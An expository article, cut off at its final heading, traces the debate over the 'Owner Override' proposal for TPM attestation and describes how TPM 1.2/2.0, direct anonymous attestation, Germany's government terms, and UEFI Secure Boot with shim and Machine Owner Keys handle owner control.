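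In *Owner Override*, an October 2003 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Stefan Bechtold described a similar gap in network services. A service could communicate only with programs that hold a certain secret, and use sealed storage to tie that secret to its own program. Bechtold called the override "under-inclusive" because it would not prevent this. The override might still help when the program first obtains the secret. If the service sends the secret only after an attestation, an owner could falsify the attestation and receive the secret in a different program. If the secret comes inside the program, a skilled owner might extract it. Bechtold thought these workarounds might be too hard for the average user.

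Unlimited Freedom's blogger thought lock-in was not always harmful. People on holiday can eat only at local restaurants, but they consider this when choosing a destination, and software buyers could consider lock-in before they buy. The comparison works if buyers know about the restriction in advance and can leave easily. But a holiday ends after a week or two, while leaving gets harder for a firm as its collection of sealed documents grows.

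### Bechtold's rule against misuse

Bechtold also found the override "over-inclusive". It would defeat DRM completely, and although he was critical of DRM, he did not want to ban it from trusted computing. It would also harm every other service that has to guard against malicious users. EFF accepted both effects, so they disagreed here about values, not about how the override works.

Bechtold's legal objection was more tentative. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and the European Copyright Directive restrict the circumvention of copy protection, and he was not sure that the law would allow an override in all cases. The legal risk seems greatest when an owner falsifies a report to obtain a protected film, and smaller when the owner only wants to use a different browser.

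Readers of Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) also discussed the law. Felten had written there that the override would largely remove the technology's disadvantages and keep most of its security benefits. One reader thought the override unnecessary because people would soon sell modifications like the "mod chips" that defeat restrictions on game consoles. Another replied that owners should not have to attack their own computers, that hardware attacks are much more expensive than software attacks, and that the DMCA might discourage people from supplying the modifications.

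As an alternative, Bechtold suggested regulating how verifiers use accurate reports. A service could demand true PCR values and refuse a PC for security reasons, but it could not reject software that was just as secure as its own. AOL, for instance, could not have shut Yahoo's program out of its instant-messaging network merely because Yahoo was a competitor. He modeled this on the 2002 settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which let Microsoft withhold the interfaces of its DRM and security technologies from other companies, but not just to prevent competition.

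The rule would preserve the anti-cheating systems and anonymous networks that the override defeats, since their operators have real security reasons. But somebody would have to enforce it, and Bechtold doubted that the United States would adopt it soon. He warned that companies could easily present an anticompetitive decision as a security measure, a danger the court in the Microsoft case had also noted.

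Even an honest verifier could shut out legitimate software under such a rule. Schoen gave the example of Netrek, an open-source online game whose servers accept only approved copies of the player's program, to prevent cheating. Netrek's developers wanted other people to write compatible programs, but anyone who compiled a modified version from the public source code could not use it on those servers until someone had examined and approved it. Netrek enforced this with ordinary software, which was not very robust, and a TPM would have made the barrier much stronger.

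Someone also has to pay for the examination. Schoen estimated that showing that a new platform was as secure as an approved one might cost millions of dollars. A verifier has good reason to pay for research on Windows, which most of its customers use, but little reason to pay for research on a rare operating system. Previously, the developers of a rare system could make it compatible themselves, as Samba's developers did. Attestation would make them depend on the verifier. Bechtold's rule prohibits rejecting a system known to be equally secure, but does not require anyone to find out whether a system is. With the override, users of the rare system would not need the verifier's approval, though they would have to misreport what they were running.

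Bechtold did not choose between the two approaches. He guessed that lawyers would tend to prefer the rule and technologists the override.

### The right to decline

The case for the override depends heavily on whether owners can simply refuse to attest. Unlimited Freedom's blogger argued that a service which demands attestation does not restrict anyone's choice, because people can do without the service. The blogger added that if the terms are as bad as EFF feared, competitors can win customers by offering better ones. In the mailing-list discussion, Wagner argued that attestation does not let remote parties control a computer directly but gives them a new way to exert control, with much the same result. Arbaugh replied that, by that reasoning, strong authentication would give them just as much control, because a service that checks identities also decides whom to deal with. He saw no loss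 of control as long as the owner decides when to attest.

EFF had already argued that economic pressure could make refusal meaningless. It was responding to Intel's draft policy for LaGrande, which promised that owners would have to opt in. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, objected that someone who never opts in can still be worse off because other people have. Suppose 950 of a website's 1,000 customers can prove that they use an approved browser. The site can then afford to turn away the other 50, who previously had access and have changed nothing. The TCPA had even made universal adoption a goal, saying in a January 2000 white paper that every PC would have hardware-based trust.

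Schoen, following the economist Thomas Schelling, compared PC owners to voters in a secret ballot. Voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to, so there is no point in threatening or bribing them. PC owners likewise could not prove what software they were running, so a company could not reliably punish them for using the wrong program or for refusing to identify it. Ordinary attestation would take this protection away. The override would restore it, because a company could not trust a report that the owner had both the ability and a reason to falsify.

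The analogy is persuasive for services that already operate without attestation, such as online banking in 2003. If reliable attestation is impossible, the bank will probably keep serving everyone. The analogy is weaker for services that would not exist without attestation. A studio that refuses to rent out films unless it can control the player might respond to the override by not renting to PC owners.

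Intel's draft policy also promised owners control over the functions "to the degree feasible", but the only control it described was switching them on and off. Schoen replied that nobody would claim a buyer controls a computer just because it has a power switch. He thought owners should be able to choose whether to send an attestation and which PCR values it contains.

A draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles* criticised coercing people into using a TPM, but allowed it where it was "completely appropriate", for instance when an industry needed it to stay in business. The draft suggested that a bank that did not insist on attestation might soon become insolvent. Schoen pointed out in his 2004 comments that no bank insisted on it then, and that even the rise of phishing had not caused any widely publicised bank failures. He feared that the exception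 would spread, because once one company demanded attestation, its competitors could say that they had to do the same.

### The industry's response

Schoen wrote in Linux Journal that companies had so far "resisted" the override, and at the end of December 2003 he wrote that no vendor had shown much interest in it. Some vendors worried that a criminal could phone an owner, pretend to be from the bank and talk the owner into pressing the override button. Schoen agreed that this was a real problem and doubted that it had a technical solution. A vendor could withhold control to protect owners from being tricked into misusing it, but the vendor could then abuse that power.

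Members of the Trusted Computing Group also defended attestation as useful for contracts between companies. A manufacturer might send trade secrets to a contractor on condition that the contractor's PCs restrict copying. The contractor owns those PCs, so the override would let it secretly break its promise, and the manufacturer could rely less on that promise. Schoen thought the market for such arrangements was mostly speculative, but in his 2004 comments he looked for designs that would allow them without exposing the public to the same demands.

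One possibility was to let independent parties certify TPMs in place of the manufacturers, so that only organisations that had registered with each other could rely on each other's reports. Schoen had not worked out the mechanism.

Another idea was to make attestations slow to verify. The TPM would sign quickly, but the verifier would have to solve a mathematical puzzle that extra processors could not speed up. If each check took ten minutes, a manufacturer could check 30 of its contractor's PCs with five hours of computing. A bank with a million logins a day would need almost 7,000 processors working around the clock, and its customers would have to wait ten minutes to log in.

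He also offered two variants of the override that needed fewer changes to the TPM. Nikita Borisov had suggested giving the owner the private attestation key, a scheme known as "owner gets key". In the other variant, the owner could generate the key outside the TPM and then load it. In both cases the owner could sign any report in ordinary software, and a verifier would have to trust the owner as well as the chip.

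The Trusted Computing Group adopted none of these ideas in the final version of its Principles, published in May 2005, but it did tighten one rule that Schoen had criticised. The draft had said that an application should refuse to work with other software only for "clearly-articulated" security goals, and Schoen had asked to whom the company must articulate them. The final version called for "clearly-disclosed and publicly-available" goals. Bechtold, who reviewed it in Stanford CIS's *Comments TCG Best Practices Committee Document* (2005), thought the principle was good but the wording was hard to apply. The principle resembles his own rule against misuse, except that no court or regulator would enforce the TCG's version.

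The group described the document as guidance and said it could do little to stop a manufacturer determined to ignore it. The group owned no patents on the technology, so it could not impose conditions through licences. Ross Anderson argued that it should have organised itself to be able to do so. Bechtold doubted that its members would have agreed to pool their patents, and thought the document might be the best the group could manage. Schoen had less sympathy for Intel, which had also made its LaGrande policy voluntary. Intel helped to license a copy-protection system called DTCP under a binding 49-page contract, and Schoen saw no reason why it could not protect PC owners in the same way.

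In *Should Consumers Trust "Trusted Computing"?*, a report for the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a Canadian consumer advocacy group, Hariton and Palihapitya (2005) wrote that the override might protect users' privacy if implemented successfully.

A further difficulty was that the Trusted Computing Group's Principles define the owner as the owner of the system whose policy the TPM helps to carry out. Bechtold warned that mobile network operators wanted to treat phones as part of their networks, which would make the operator the owner and the customer only a user. The operator would then hold the credentials, so even a TPM with Owner Override would do nothing for the person who bought the phone.

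## What the TPM gave owners once it shipped

The Trusted Computing Group published TPM 1.2 in 2003 and the first versions of its successor, TPM 2.0, in 2013. Neither includes the Owner Override that the industry had rejected. Both give owners wide powers over the keys inside the chip, but no way to make a certified key sign a false report.

### Taking ownership

A TPM 1.2 usually arrived switched off. The buyer turned it on in the firmware settings and took ownership by setting an owner password. The chip then generated a random storage root key, which encrypted the other keys the owner created. Because the chip had little memory, it returned each new key to the PC encrypted, and the program that requested the key stored it on disk until the next use.

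Clearing the chip erases the owner password and the storage root key. The keys encrypted under it become useless, and any data sealed with them is lost unless the owner has a recovery key. A company might clear a laptop's TPM before selling the laptop.

| Can the owner... | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| take ownership? | Yes, with one password for the whole chip | Yes, with separate passwords for separate groups of keys |
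| clear the chip? | Yes, with the password or by physical presence | Yes, with a password or through the firmware |
| switch it off? | Yes, with the password or by physical presence | Yes, through the firmware on most PCs |
| create keys? | Yes | Yes |
| read the private endorsement key? | No | No |
| sign false PCR values with a certified attestation key? | No | No |

Owners often leave all this to the operating system. Windows normally takes ownership automatically, and since 2016 it has by default set the owner password to a random value and discarded it, so nobody knows it. The owner can still clear the TPM from the firmware settings.

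### The endorsement key and attestation keys

Clearing the chip doesn't change the endorsement key, so a laptop's second owner has the same one as the first. This key normally only decrypts messages. Attestation keys sign the reports, and an owner can create many of them.

Before it certifies an attestation key, a certificate authority needs proof that the key is inside a genuine TPM. TPM 2.0 provides that proof in five steps:

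1. The TPM creates the attestation key. The owner sends the authority its public half and the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key.
2. The authority checks the certificate and the attestation key's listed properties, including whether the key can ever leave the TPM.
3. The authority encrypts a random secret so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it, and ties it to a hash of the attestation key's public half and properties.
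4. The TPM decrypts the secret, but releases it only if it holds a key that matches the hash.
5. The owner returns the secret, and the authority issues the certificate.

The second step blocks a variant of the override that Schoen had suggested, in which the owner generates an attestation key outside the TPM and loads it. TPM 2.0 lets owners import keys, but an imported key cannot have the property that marks a key as permanently confined to one TPM. An authority that checks for this property will therefore refuse to certify it.

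### Who controls each hierarchy

TPM 1.2 has only one owner password, so a single administrator controls nearly everything. TPM 2.0 divides its keys into hierarchies, each of which is a family of keys with its own secret seed and its own password. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted platform module library* (2015), the international edition of the specification, has separate controls for the platform, the owner and a "privacy administrator". They correspond to three permanent hierarchies:

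- The PC maker's firmware controls the platform hierarchy. The password is blank when the PC starts, and the firmware normally sets a random one before the operating system loads. With this authority the firmware can clear the TPM without the owner's password.
- The owner controls the storage hierarchy, which holds ordinary keys and sealed data such as disk-encryption keys. Clearing the TPM gives this hierarchy a new seed.
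- The privacy administrator, who is usually the owner or someone the owner appoints, controls the endorsement hierarchy. It contains the endorsement key, and its password determines who can use that key to have attestation keys certified.

The company that bought the laptop in the earlier example can therefore hold two of the three passwords, and the laptop maker's firmware holds the third. This lets the firmware keep using the TPM for its own checks after the owner disables the storage hierarchy, but it also means the owner is not the highest authority on the chip.

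Even the firmware cannot use its authority to forge a convincing report. It can replace the endorsement hierarchy's seed, but this produces a new endorsement key that the manufacturer's certificate doesn't cover.

### Direct anonymous attestation

The five-step procedure has the same privacy problem as Palladium's design, because the certificate authority can link each attestation key to a machine. If an owner uses one attestation key with a bank and another with a political forum, the authority can tell that both keys belong to the same PC. The authority could share this information, or an intruder could steal it.

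Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard designed direct anonymous attestation to solve this problem, and the Trusted Computing Group included it in TPM 1.2. The TPM chooses a secret number and uses its endorsement key to convince an issuer, such as the manufacturer, that the chip is genuine. The issuer signs the secret number without seeing it. The TPM can then give any verifier a zero-knowledge proof that it has a number signed by the issuer, without revealing the number or the signature. Each proof also authenticates a message, such as a report of PCR values or the public half of a new attestation key. Even if the issuer and the verifier compare their records, they cannot tell which TPM produced the proof.

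Complete anonymity would make it hard to exclude a TPM whose secret someone had extracted. The scheme therefore adds a pseudonym to each proof, which the TPM calculates by raising a base number to the power of its secret and taking the remainder after division by a large prime. In a toy version, the prime is 23 and the TPM's secret is 7. A bank always uses the base 2 and a forum always uses the base 3:

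- For the bank, the pseudonym is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.
- For the forum, it is 3⁷ mod 23 = 2.

The bank sees 13 on every visit, so it can recognise a returning machine. With numbers of realistic size, it could not link 13 to the forum's 2. If someone publishes the secret 7, the bank can calculate the matching pseudonym and block it. A verifier can also allow a new random base for each visit. It can then still check for published secrets, but it cannot link two visits, so it cannot notice that one machine is connecting suspiciously often.

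None of this lets the owner change the report. The secret number stays in the TPM, which restricts what it signs with that number just as it does with an ordinary attestation key. The PC's main processor may do part of the calculation for the proof, but cannot complete it without the TPM. ISO/IEC (2015) describes the result as a platform that can "anonymously prove to a remote verifier what software is running". If the company's laptop is running a modified kernel, the bank will still see that and can refuse the connection, but it will not learn which laptop it is.

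For this reason, Schoen called anonymous attestation a "second-best solution" for the general public in his 2004 comments. He considered it strictly better than attestation that identifies people, but thought it best not to demand attestations from the public at all. A verifier can also remove the anonymity by demanding the endorsement certificate or requiring customers to log in under their own names.

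### The German government's terms

Individual buyers had little influence over these designs, but the German government bought computers in large numbers and stated its conditions early. Its information security agency, the BSI, set up a 17-member project group on the TPM and Palladium in August 2002. In a reply to members of parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“*, 2003), the government wrote that it would use Palladium in the federal administration only if it had complete control over all the security mechanisms and interfaces, and that it would have to verify the necessary software itself. It also saw a danger of far-reaching censorship if an outside authority could set the rules for using documents. Weis and Bogk (2004) quote another statement in which the government called for the TPM to be a separate chip so that examiners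 could test it properly.

The German Federal Government's *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012) set out fuller terms. The government supported trusted computing in general, but on these conditions, among others:

- Owners must be able to manage and monitor all the trusted-computing functions of their devices, and may hand control to a manufacturer only by informed consent.
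- Devices must arrive with the functions switched off. Owners must be able to switch them off again later without affecting hardware and software that doesn't use them.
- In public administration, nobody may force the owner to give up even partial control to an outside party.
- The standards must be available to everyone in full and free of licence fees, and devices must have no undocumented functions.
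- Security-critical networks may use only certified TPMs. The government thought that only separate chips met this condition at the time.

The government set requirements for public administration but only called on manufacturers to offer private users the same control. It acknowledged that one country acting alone had little chance of success. Kirschner (2013), the German coordinator of the Free Software Foundation Europe, wrote to a federal minister in July 2013 that manufacturers had not yet reacted to the paper.

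The white paper doesn't mention attestation. Its demand for "complete control" could be read to include the power to change an attestation report, but its specific terms cover only consent, monitoring and switching the functions on or off. A government that wants to check its own laptops has good reason to keep their reports truthful, so it may not have wanted an override.

### The dispute over Windows 8

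In August 2013 the news site Zeit Online reported on internal economics ministry documents that called this form of trusted computing unacceptable for the federal administration and operators of critical infrastructure. Many reports presented this as an official warning against Windows 8, but the BSI denied issuing a general warning. It said in a statement, reproduced in *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?* (Trent, 2013), that Windows 8 with a TPM could make some people considerably safer, particularly those who could not or did not want to manage their own security and trusted the manufacturer to do it.

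However, the BSI saw a "loss of control" over the operating system and hardware when a PC combined Windows 8 with TPM 2.0. It warned that a mistake by the manufacturer, operating-system vendor or owner could stop a PC from working and leave the hardware permanently unusable, and that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage. Reuters (2013) noted that the agency did not explain exactly how the loss of control could occur. The BSI was mainly concerned about availability, which had received less attention in the debates over Palladium than copy protection and lock-in.

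Microsoft defended the new default in a reply printed in Redmond Magazine's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013). It had designed TPM 2.0 to be on by default because most people accept defaults, and it argued that requiring users to turn the chip on would leave them less secure. It called government policies that promoted this outcome "ill-advised". Customers who objected could buy PCs on which the manufacturer had disabled the TPM, or clear the TPM and let another operating system take ownership.

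The argument about defaults is strong, since a stolen laptop gets no protection from disk encryption that its owner never turned on. But Microsoft's first remedy depended on the PC maker. A government ordering thousands of PCs could have them delivered with the TPM disabled, while someone buying a single laptop had to take what the shop sold. The remedy also applied only to x86 PCs, which excluded Microsoft's Windows RT tablets.

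A more serious allegation, that the chip had a back door, has weaker support. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* repeated Zeit's claims that the TPM 2.0 group had "simply rebuffed" German attempts to influence the design, and that someone at a meeting had said, "The NSA agrees." Microsoft later won changes to Zeit's article in court, according to the German magazine GameStar. Even if it was reported accurately, an unattributed remark at a meeting would not show that the back door existed.

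Germany also objected through the official standards process when the Trusted Computing Group submitted TPM 2.0 as an international standard. Its standards body, DIN, asked for the proposal to be withdrawn on procedural grounds and added that the proposal did not ensure conformity with the white paper. The joint committee of ISO and IEC still approved the specification, which became an international standard in 2015, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*.

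| German demand | What happened |
|---|---|
| Delivery with the TPM switched off | Microsoft required most new Windows 10 models to have TPM 2.0 switched on from July 2016. |
| A way to switch it off later | Most PCs have a firmware setting, but Windows 11 officially requires a TPM. |
| Complete control for the owner | Owners control the storage and endorsement hierarchies, but the firmware controls the platform hierarchy. |
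| Standards available to everyone | The Trusted Computing Group publishes the full specification on its website. |
| Certified separate chips for sensitive networks | Buyers can specify them, but many consumer PCs have a TPM built into the processor's firmware. |

The government had the most success with terms it could meet by choosing what to buy, such as separate chips, and the least with the default setting, which would have required Microsoft to change its product for everyone.

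### The early predictions in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a requirement for the ordinary editions of Windows 11, and in October 2025 it ended standard support for Windows 10. Muratovic (2026), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 in Cyber-Sicherheit, Anwendung und Kritik*, attributes the chip's renewed importance to this "mandatory upgrade". Schoen's 2004 list of likely harms had included forced upgrades. Microsoft could force this one without attestation because its installer checks for the chip. Owners can bypass the check, but Microsoft doesn't support the resulting installation. The requirement also weakens the company's 2013 assurance that customers could buy PCs with the TPM disabled, since a PC without a working TPM doesn't qualify for the ordinary editions of Windows 11.

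Schoen's prediction about online games has largely come true. Riot Games began requiring TPM 2.0 and UEFI Secure Boot from Windows 11 players of *Valorant* in 2021. Activision announced in August 2025 that *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* would require both on PCs, and later said it would verify players' systems remotely through a Microsoft attestation service. Honest players benefit if this keeps cheats out of their matches, but owners who want to play must configure their PCs as the game company demands, even if they have never cheated.

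The prediction that banks would demand attestation has come true on phones rather than PCs. Android phones generally use a protected part of the main processor or a separate security chip instead of a TPM. An app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether the phone is running a certified version of Android, and the app's maker decides what to do with the result. In May 2025 Google began relying on hardware-backed evidence for more of these checks on recent versions of Android. Some banks block their apps from running on GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android designed for security, because Google hasn't certified it. Bechtold's proposed rule against misuse would have prohibited this if the bank knew that GrapheneOS was just as secure.

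Phones also fit Schoen's argument that widespread adoption makes attestation harder to refuse. Nearly all Android phones sold in Europe and North America can pass Google's check, so a bank loses few customers by requiring it. Websites generally do not require attestation from PCs. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request an attestation of a visitor's browser and device. Critics objected that websites could use it to exclude independent browsers, and Google abandoned the proposal that November.

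Schoen's list also included the risk of losing documents permanently after a hardware failure or upgrade. This can now happen to a BitLocker user with no recovery key. If the motherboard fails, the TPM that held the disk's key is gone, and the files are unreadable even if the disk is undamaged. A saved recovery key prevents the loss. When Windows turns on encryption automatically, it usually stores a recovery key in the customer's Microsoft account, which gives Microsoft a copy.

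Several of the most serious predictions have not come true on PCs. TPMs have not stopped people from installing Linux. Spyware that uses a TPM to hide, another of Schoen's fears, has not become a common problem. Mainstream word processors do not seal documents to the TPM to keep competing programs from opening them, as Anderson feared, or download lists of banned documents that they must refuse to display. Sealed storage would make both possible, but people now expect to open the same document on a phone, a PC and the web, and a file sealed to one machine's TPM would open only on that machine.

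## UEFI Secure Boot and the owner's right to enrol keys

Secure Boot is a firmware feature that can stop software from starting on a PC, whereas a TPM only records what starts. It is part of UEFI, the standard that replaced the BIOS as the first software a PC runs, and Microsoft made it a condition of the Windows 8 logo. Secure Boot did not restrict new PCs to Windows, which Linux developers had worried about in 2011. On most PCs the owner can replace every key that determines which operating system may start. Few owners do so, and owners who run Linux usually rely on a signature from Microsoft.

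Edge (2012), in *LSS*, reported a Linux Security Summit talk in which the developer Matthew Garrett explained why Secure Boot was worth having. Operating systems had become harder to attack, so malware was moving to an earlier stage of the boot process. On a BIOS PC, it could replace the first code on the disk and alter the operating system as it loaded. When a program later checked that code, the malware could return a clean copy. Secure Boot firmware prevents this by refusing to run unapproved loaders.

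### The key structure

Secure Boot uses one key and three lists, all of which the firmware keeps in protected storage. *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance*, a Microsoft guide for PC makers by Manan and van der Hoeven, explains who normally controls each.

| Item | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | Approves its own replacement and changes to the list of key exchange keys | The PC maker |
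| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Approve changes to the two databases below | Microsoft, and sometimes the PC maker |
| Allowed database (db) | Lists the keys, certificates and hashes of code that may start | Microsoft and the PC maker supply the entries |
| Forbidden database (dbx) | Lists the keys, certificates and hashes of code that must not start | Microsoft supplies the entries |

Before the firmware runs a bootloader, it checks the forbidden database for the loader's hash and signer. If it finds either, it refuses to run the loader, even if the allowed database also has a match. Otherwise, it runs the loader only if the allowed database has an entry that covers it.

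The allowed database usually contains two Microsoft certificates. One covers Windows, and the other, the "third-party" certificate, covers software from other companies that Microsoft has agreed to sign, including Linux loaders and the start-up code on graphics cards. The guide told PC makers to include the Windows certificate and to consider including the third-party one.

A separate key, which the PC maker also holds, signs firmware updates. On some machines the maker burns this key or its hash into fuses. (Some AMD server processors are also permanently tied to one signing key.) An owner who controls the platform key and all three lists therefore still cannot install their own firmware on the PC.

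### Setup mode and user mode

A PC with no platform key is in setup mode. Software can write to the lists without any signature, and Secure Boot is off. Installing a platform key moves the PC into user mode, where every change needs a signature:

- The current platform key must sign a replacement platform key.
- The platform key must also sign changes to the list of key exchange keys.
- Any one of the key exchange keys can sign changes to the allowed or forbidden database.

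Removing the platform key returns the PC to setup mode. Anyone who has the private half of the key can sign a request to remove it, but normally only the PC maker has that half. The firmware can also offer a menu that lets a person at the keyboard clear the key without signing anything. This menu gives the owner the same power over the lists as the maker, and without it the owner has none.

The menu relies on physical presence, as Schoen's Owner Override would have. The owner can use it to change which software the PC will run, but not to falsify a TPM's report.

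### Garrett's warning and Microsoft's reply

Garrett, who then worked at the Linux company Red Hat, learned of the Windows 8 requirement in August 2011 and warned about it that September. Microsoft answered on 22 September with a post by Tony Mangefeste, *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, in which he wrote that "the customer is in control of their PC". He said that Secure Boot was a feature of UEFI, not of Windows 8, and that Microsoft did not dictate the firmware settings that affected other operating systems. PC makers, he said, could decide how to manage the certificates and whether to let customers turn Secure Boot off. As an example, he showed a Samsung tablet that Microsoft had given to developers, whose firmware menu had an option to turn it off.

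Garrett replied the next day on his blog, mjg59, that every statement in the post was accurate but the post as a whole was misleading. The draft certification rules required Secure Boot to be on. They did not require an option to turn it off or any keys except Microsoft's, and hardware companies had already told Red Hat that some machines would not have the option. He thought Microsoft's claim was true only if "customer" meant the hardware manufacturer.

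Garrett's main argument was about bargaining power. UEFI had no central authority to issue signing keys, so each operating-system company would have to persuade each PC maker to include its key. Microsoft had well over 90% of the desktop market and paid incentives to makers of certified PCs. Garrett later described the profit on a laptop as "pennies", which made those payments hard to refuse. Microsoft could therefore get its key into every PC, while Red Hat, Canonical and even component makers such as Nvidia could not. A buyer might be unable to install Linux, or even to replace a graphics card with one from another company. He added that owners with no control over the keys could block any operating system except Windows, because they could not remove Microsoft's key.

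Others thought that makers would include an off switch without being told to. Brockmeier (2011), in *An update on UEFI secure boot*, quoted Mark Doran, president of the UEFI Forum, the industry group behind the standard. Doran had asked around and found nobody planning a PC without the switch, apart from kiosks. Makers still had customers who wanted older versions of Windows, which Secure Boot would block, so they had a good commercial reason to include the switch for as long as that demand lasted.

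Garrett also thought a switch was not enough, because Linux users would have to give up a useful protection and Linux companies would have to explain a setting that had a different name and place on every PC. Large companies might get their keys accepted, but volunteers and people who modified their own kernels would not. He favoured a proposal to let owners install keys from removable media such as a USB stick.

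### The Linux Foundation's proposal

Bottomley and Corbet (2011), in *Making UEFI Secure Boot Work With Open Platforms*, offered a fuller plan on behalf of the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports Linux. They argued that the UEFI standard meant the platform key for the owner of the hardware, and that PCs should reach the buyer in setup mode. The plan had these steps:

1. The buyer starts an operating system for the first time, and it detects setup mode.
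2. The operating system adds its maker's key to the PC.
3. It generates a new platform key, installs the public half and saves the private half to external media for the owner. Secure Boot is now on.
4. If the owner later modifies the operating system, the owner uses the platform key to approve a new key for the modified version.
5. An owner who sells the PC or loses the private key resets the PC to setup mode.

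Bottomley and Corbet proposed that the firmware would offer to import a key from a second operating system's installation media and ask the person at the keyboard to confirm. They also proposed a neutral certificate authority, run by industry representatives, to approve signers. Without one, an owner might have to enrol another key for every new expansion card.

For buyers who did not want to manage keys, the plan let Windows install the PC maker's platform key at first start. The PC would then be locked to Windows until the owner reset it. Bottomley and Corbet believed this complied with Microsoft's draft rules.

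For someone who bought a PC with Windows on it, the plan would have had much the same result as shipping the PC with the maker's key already installed. The first person to start a new PC is also not always its owner, and one reader of Garrett's blog pointed out that shops often set up PCs before handing them over. The plan would have made more difference to people who bought a PC to run Linux, since they could have installed Linux with Secure Boot working and without opening a firmware menu.

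PC makers did not ship new PCs in setup mode by default, but most x86 PCs gained a way to return to it. Nobody volunteered to set up the neutral signing authority, which Garrett estimated in 2012 would cost at least millions of dollars and take more than a year. Microsoft's own signing service took its place.

### The Windows 8 certification rules

Microsoft changed its rules in December 2011. The new text, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 8 Secure Boot ARM Hardware* (2012), required that a physically present user be able to turn off Secure Boot without the private platform key, but prohibited turning it off on machines with ARM processors, the type used in phones and most tablets. The Windows 8.1 edition of Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems* kept both rules.

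| Rule | x86 PCs | ARM machines |
|---|---|---|
| Turning Secure Boot off in the firmware menu | Must be possible | Must not be possible |
| "Custom Mode", in which a person at the keyboard can change the keys | Must be available | Forbidden |
| Allowed database as delivered | Windows certificate, plus others the maker chooses | Windows certificate only |
| Turning Secure Boot off from software | Must not be possible | Must not be possible |

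The x86 rules let owners change the list of signers but did not guarantee them any particular tool for doing it. A maker could comply by offering a single option that cleared all the keys and put the PC in setup mode. The rules barred the firmware from offering to run a rejected loader just once, so an owner who wanted to run one had to turn Secure Boot off or enrol a key. Ordinary firmware updates had to preserve the owner's keys, and a reset to factory settings had to erase them.

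Microsoft now required PC makers to include an off switch for Secure Boot, which three months earlier it had described as their decision. The owner's right to enrol keys came from the same bargaining power that Garrett had warned about. He later added a note to his original post saying that the situation had been defused by the required off switch, the required ability to replace keys, and Microsoft's willingness to sign other companies' loaders.

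The ARM rules denied tablet owners all the control that x86 owners had gained. Doran's commercial argument may explain part of the difference, because no ARM tablet owner had an older version of Windows to go back to. Garrett noted in 2012 that the market for Windows on ARM did not yet exist, so makers could skip certification and sell ARM machines without Windows. People who bought a certified tablet with Windows RT, the ARM edition of Windows 8, had no approved way to install a different operating system, and Microsoft released no successor to Windows RT 8.1.

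The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Secure Boot* pointed out a further weakness in the certification rules, which it described as part of private contracts between Microsoft and each manufacturer. Microsoft had no duty to publish the rules and could change them at any time, so it could extend the ARM restrictions to other machines. The group wanted sellers to tell buyers about such restrictions before purchase.

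Microsoft relaxed the x86 rules for Windows 10, though how far is disputed. Fedora Project's *What is Secure boot?*, a guide from a Linux distribution, says the off switch went from a requirement to a suggestion. Peachy (2020), in a post to a Fedora mailing list, quoted a narrower rule from that year, which made the off switch and Custom Mode optional only on devices "designed to always boot with a specific secure boot configuration". The rule did not define such devices, and Peachy thought it applied only to ARM. He was replying to someone whose friends had reported laptops from large makers with neither option. These second-hand reports do not show how common such laptops were, but a maker that wanted to sell one could now cite the exception.

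Microsoft's own explanations added to the confusion. *Secure Boot* said that a user could add a loader's signature to the database and so start other operating systems. *Secure Boot Overview* said that only the PC manufacturer could edit the database, which was wrong for any x86 PC that met the Windows 8 rules.

### Shim and the owner's key list

The certification rules allowed owners to install Linux on a new x86 PC, but did not make it easy. Linux distributions wanted their installers to start on an ordinary PC without asking anyone to change firmware settings. They therefore needed a loader with a signature the PC already accepted, which in practice meant Microsoft's. Garrett called this distasteful but saw no sensible alternative.

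Free software changes often, and sending every new version to Microsoft would have been slow. The distributions therefore adopted shim, a small loader that rarely changes. Microsoft signs shim, and the distribution signs everything after it:

1. The firmware finds Microsoft's third-party certificate in the allowed database and runs shim.
2. Shim contains the distribution's public key and uses it to check the main bootloader.
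3. The bootloader calls on shim to check the kernel in the same way.
4. The kernel checks the signatures on its modules, the drivers and other parts that it loads later.

SUSE, another Linux company, proposed an addition to shim for people who wanted to sign their own software. Shim also accepts keys from a second list, which belongs to the owner. Linux users call these Machine Owner Keys, and they are kept in firmware storage that programs can change only before the operating system starts.

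To enrol a key, the owner creates a key pair, submits the public half with a Linux tool called mokutil, and chooses a one-time password. When the PC next starts, a small menu program opens before Linux loads, and the person at the keyboard confirms the request and types the password. Malware running in Linux can submit its own key but cannot confirm it in this menu. The menu looks the same on every PC, so a distribution can document it once, unlike firmware menus, which vary by manufacturer.

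This solved most of the problems Garrett had raised in 2011. Linux installs on ordinary x86 PCs with Secure Boot on. A company can build a modified kernel, sign it and run it on its laptops without asking Microsoft or the distribution, and a hobbyist can do the same at no cost.

The right to enrol keys also removed a legal difficulty. GRUB 2, the bootloader that most distributions use, is licensed under GPLv3, which limits how signatures can be used to stop people from running modified copies. Some feared that the licence would force distributions to publish their private signing keys. After discussions with Garrett and others, the Free Software Foundation concluded that distributions could keep their keys private as long as users could install their own.

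### The dependence on Microsoft's signature

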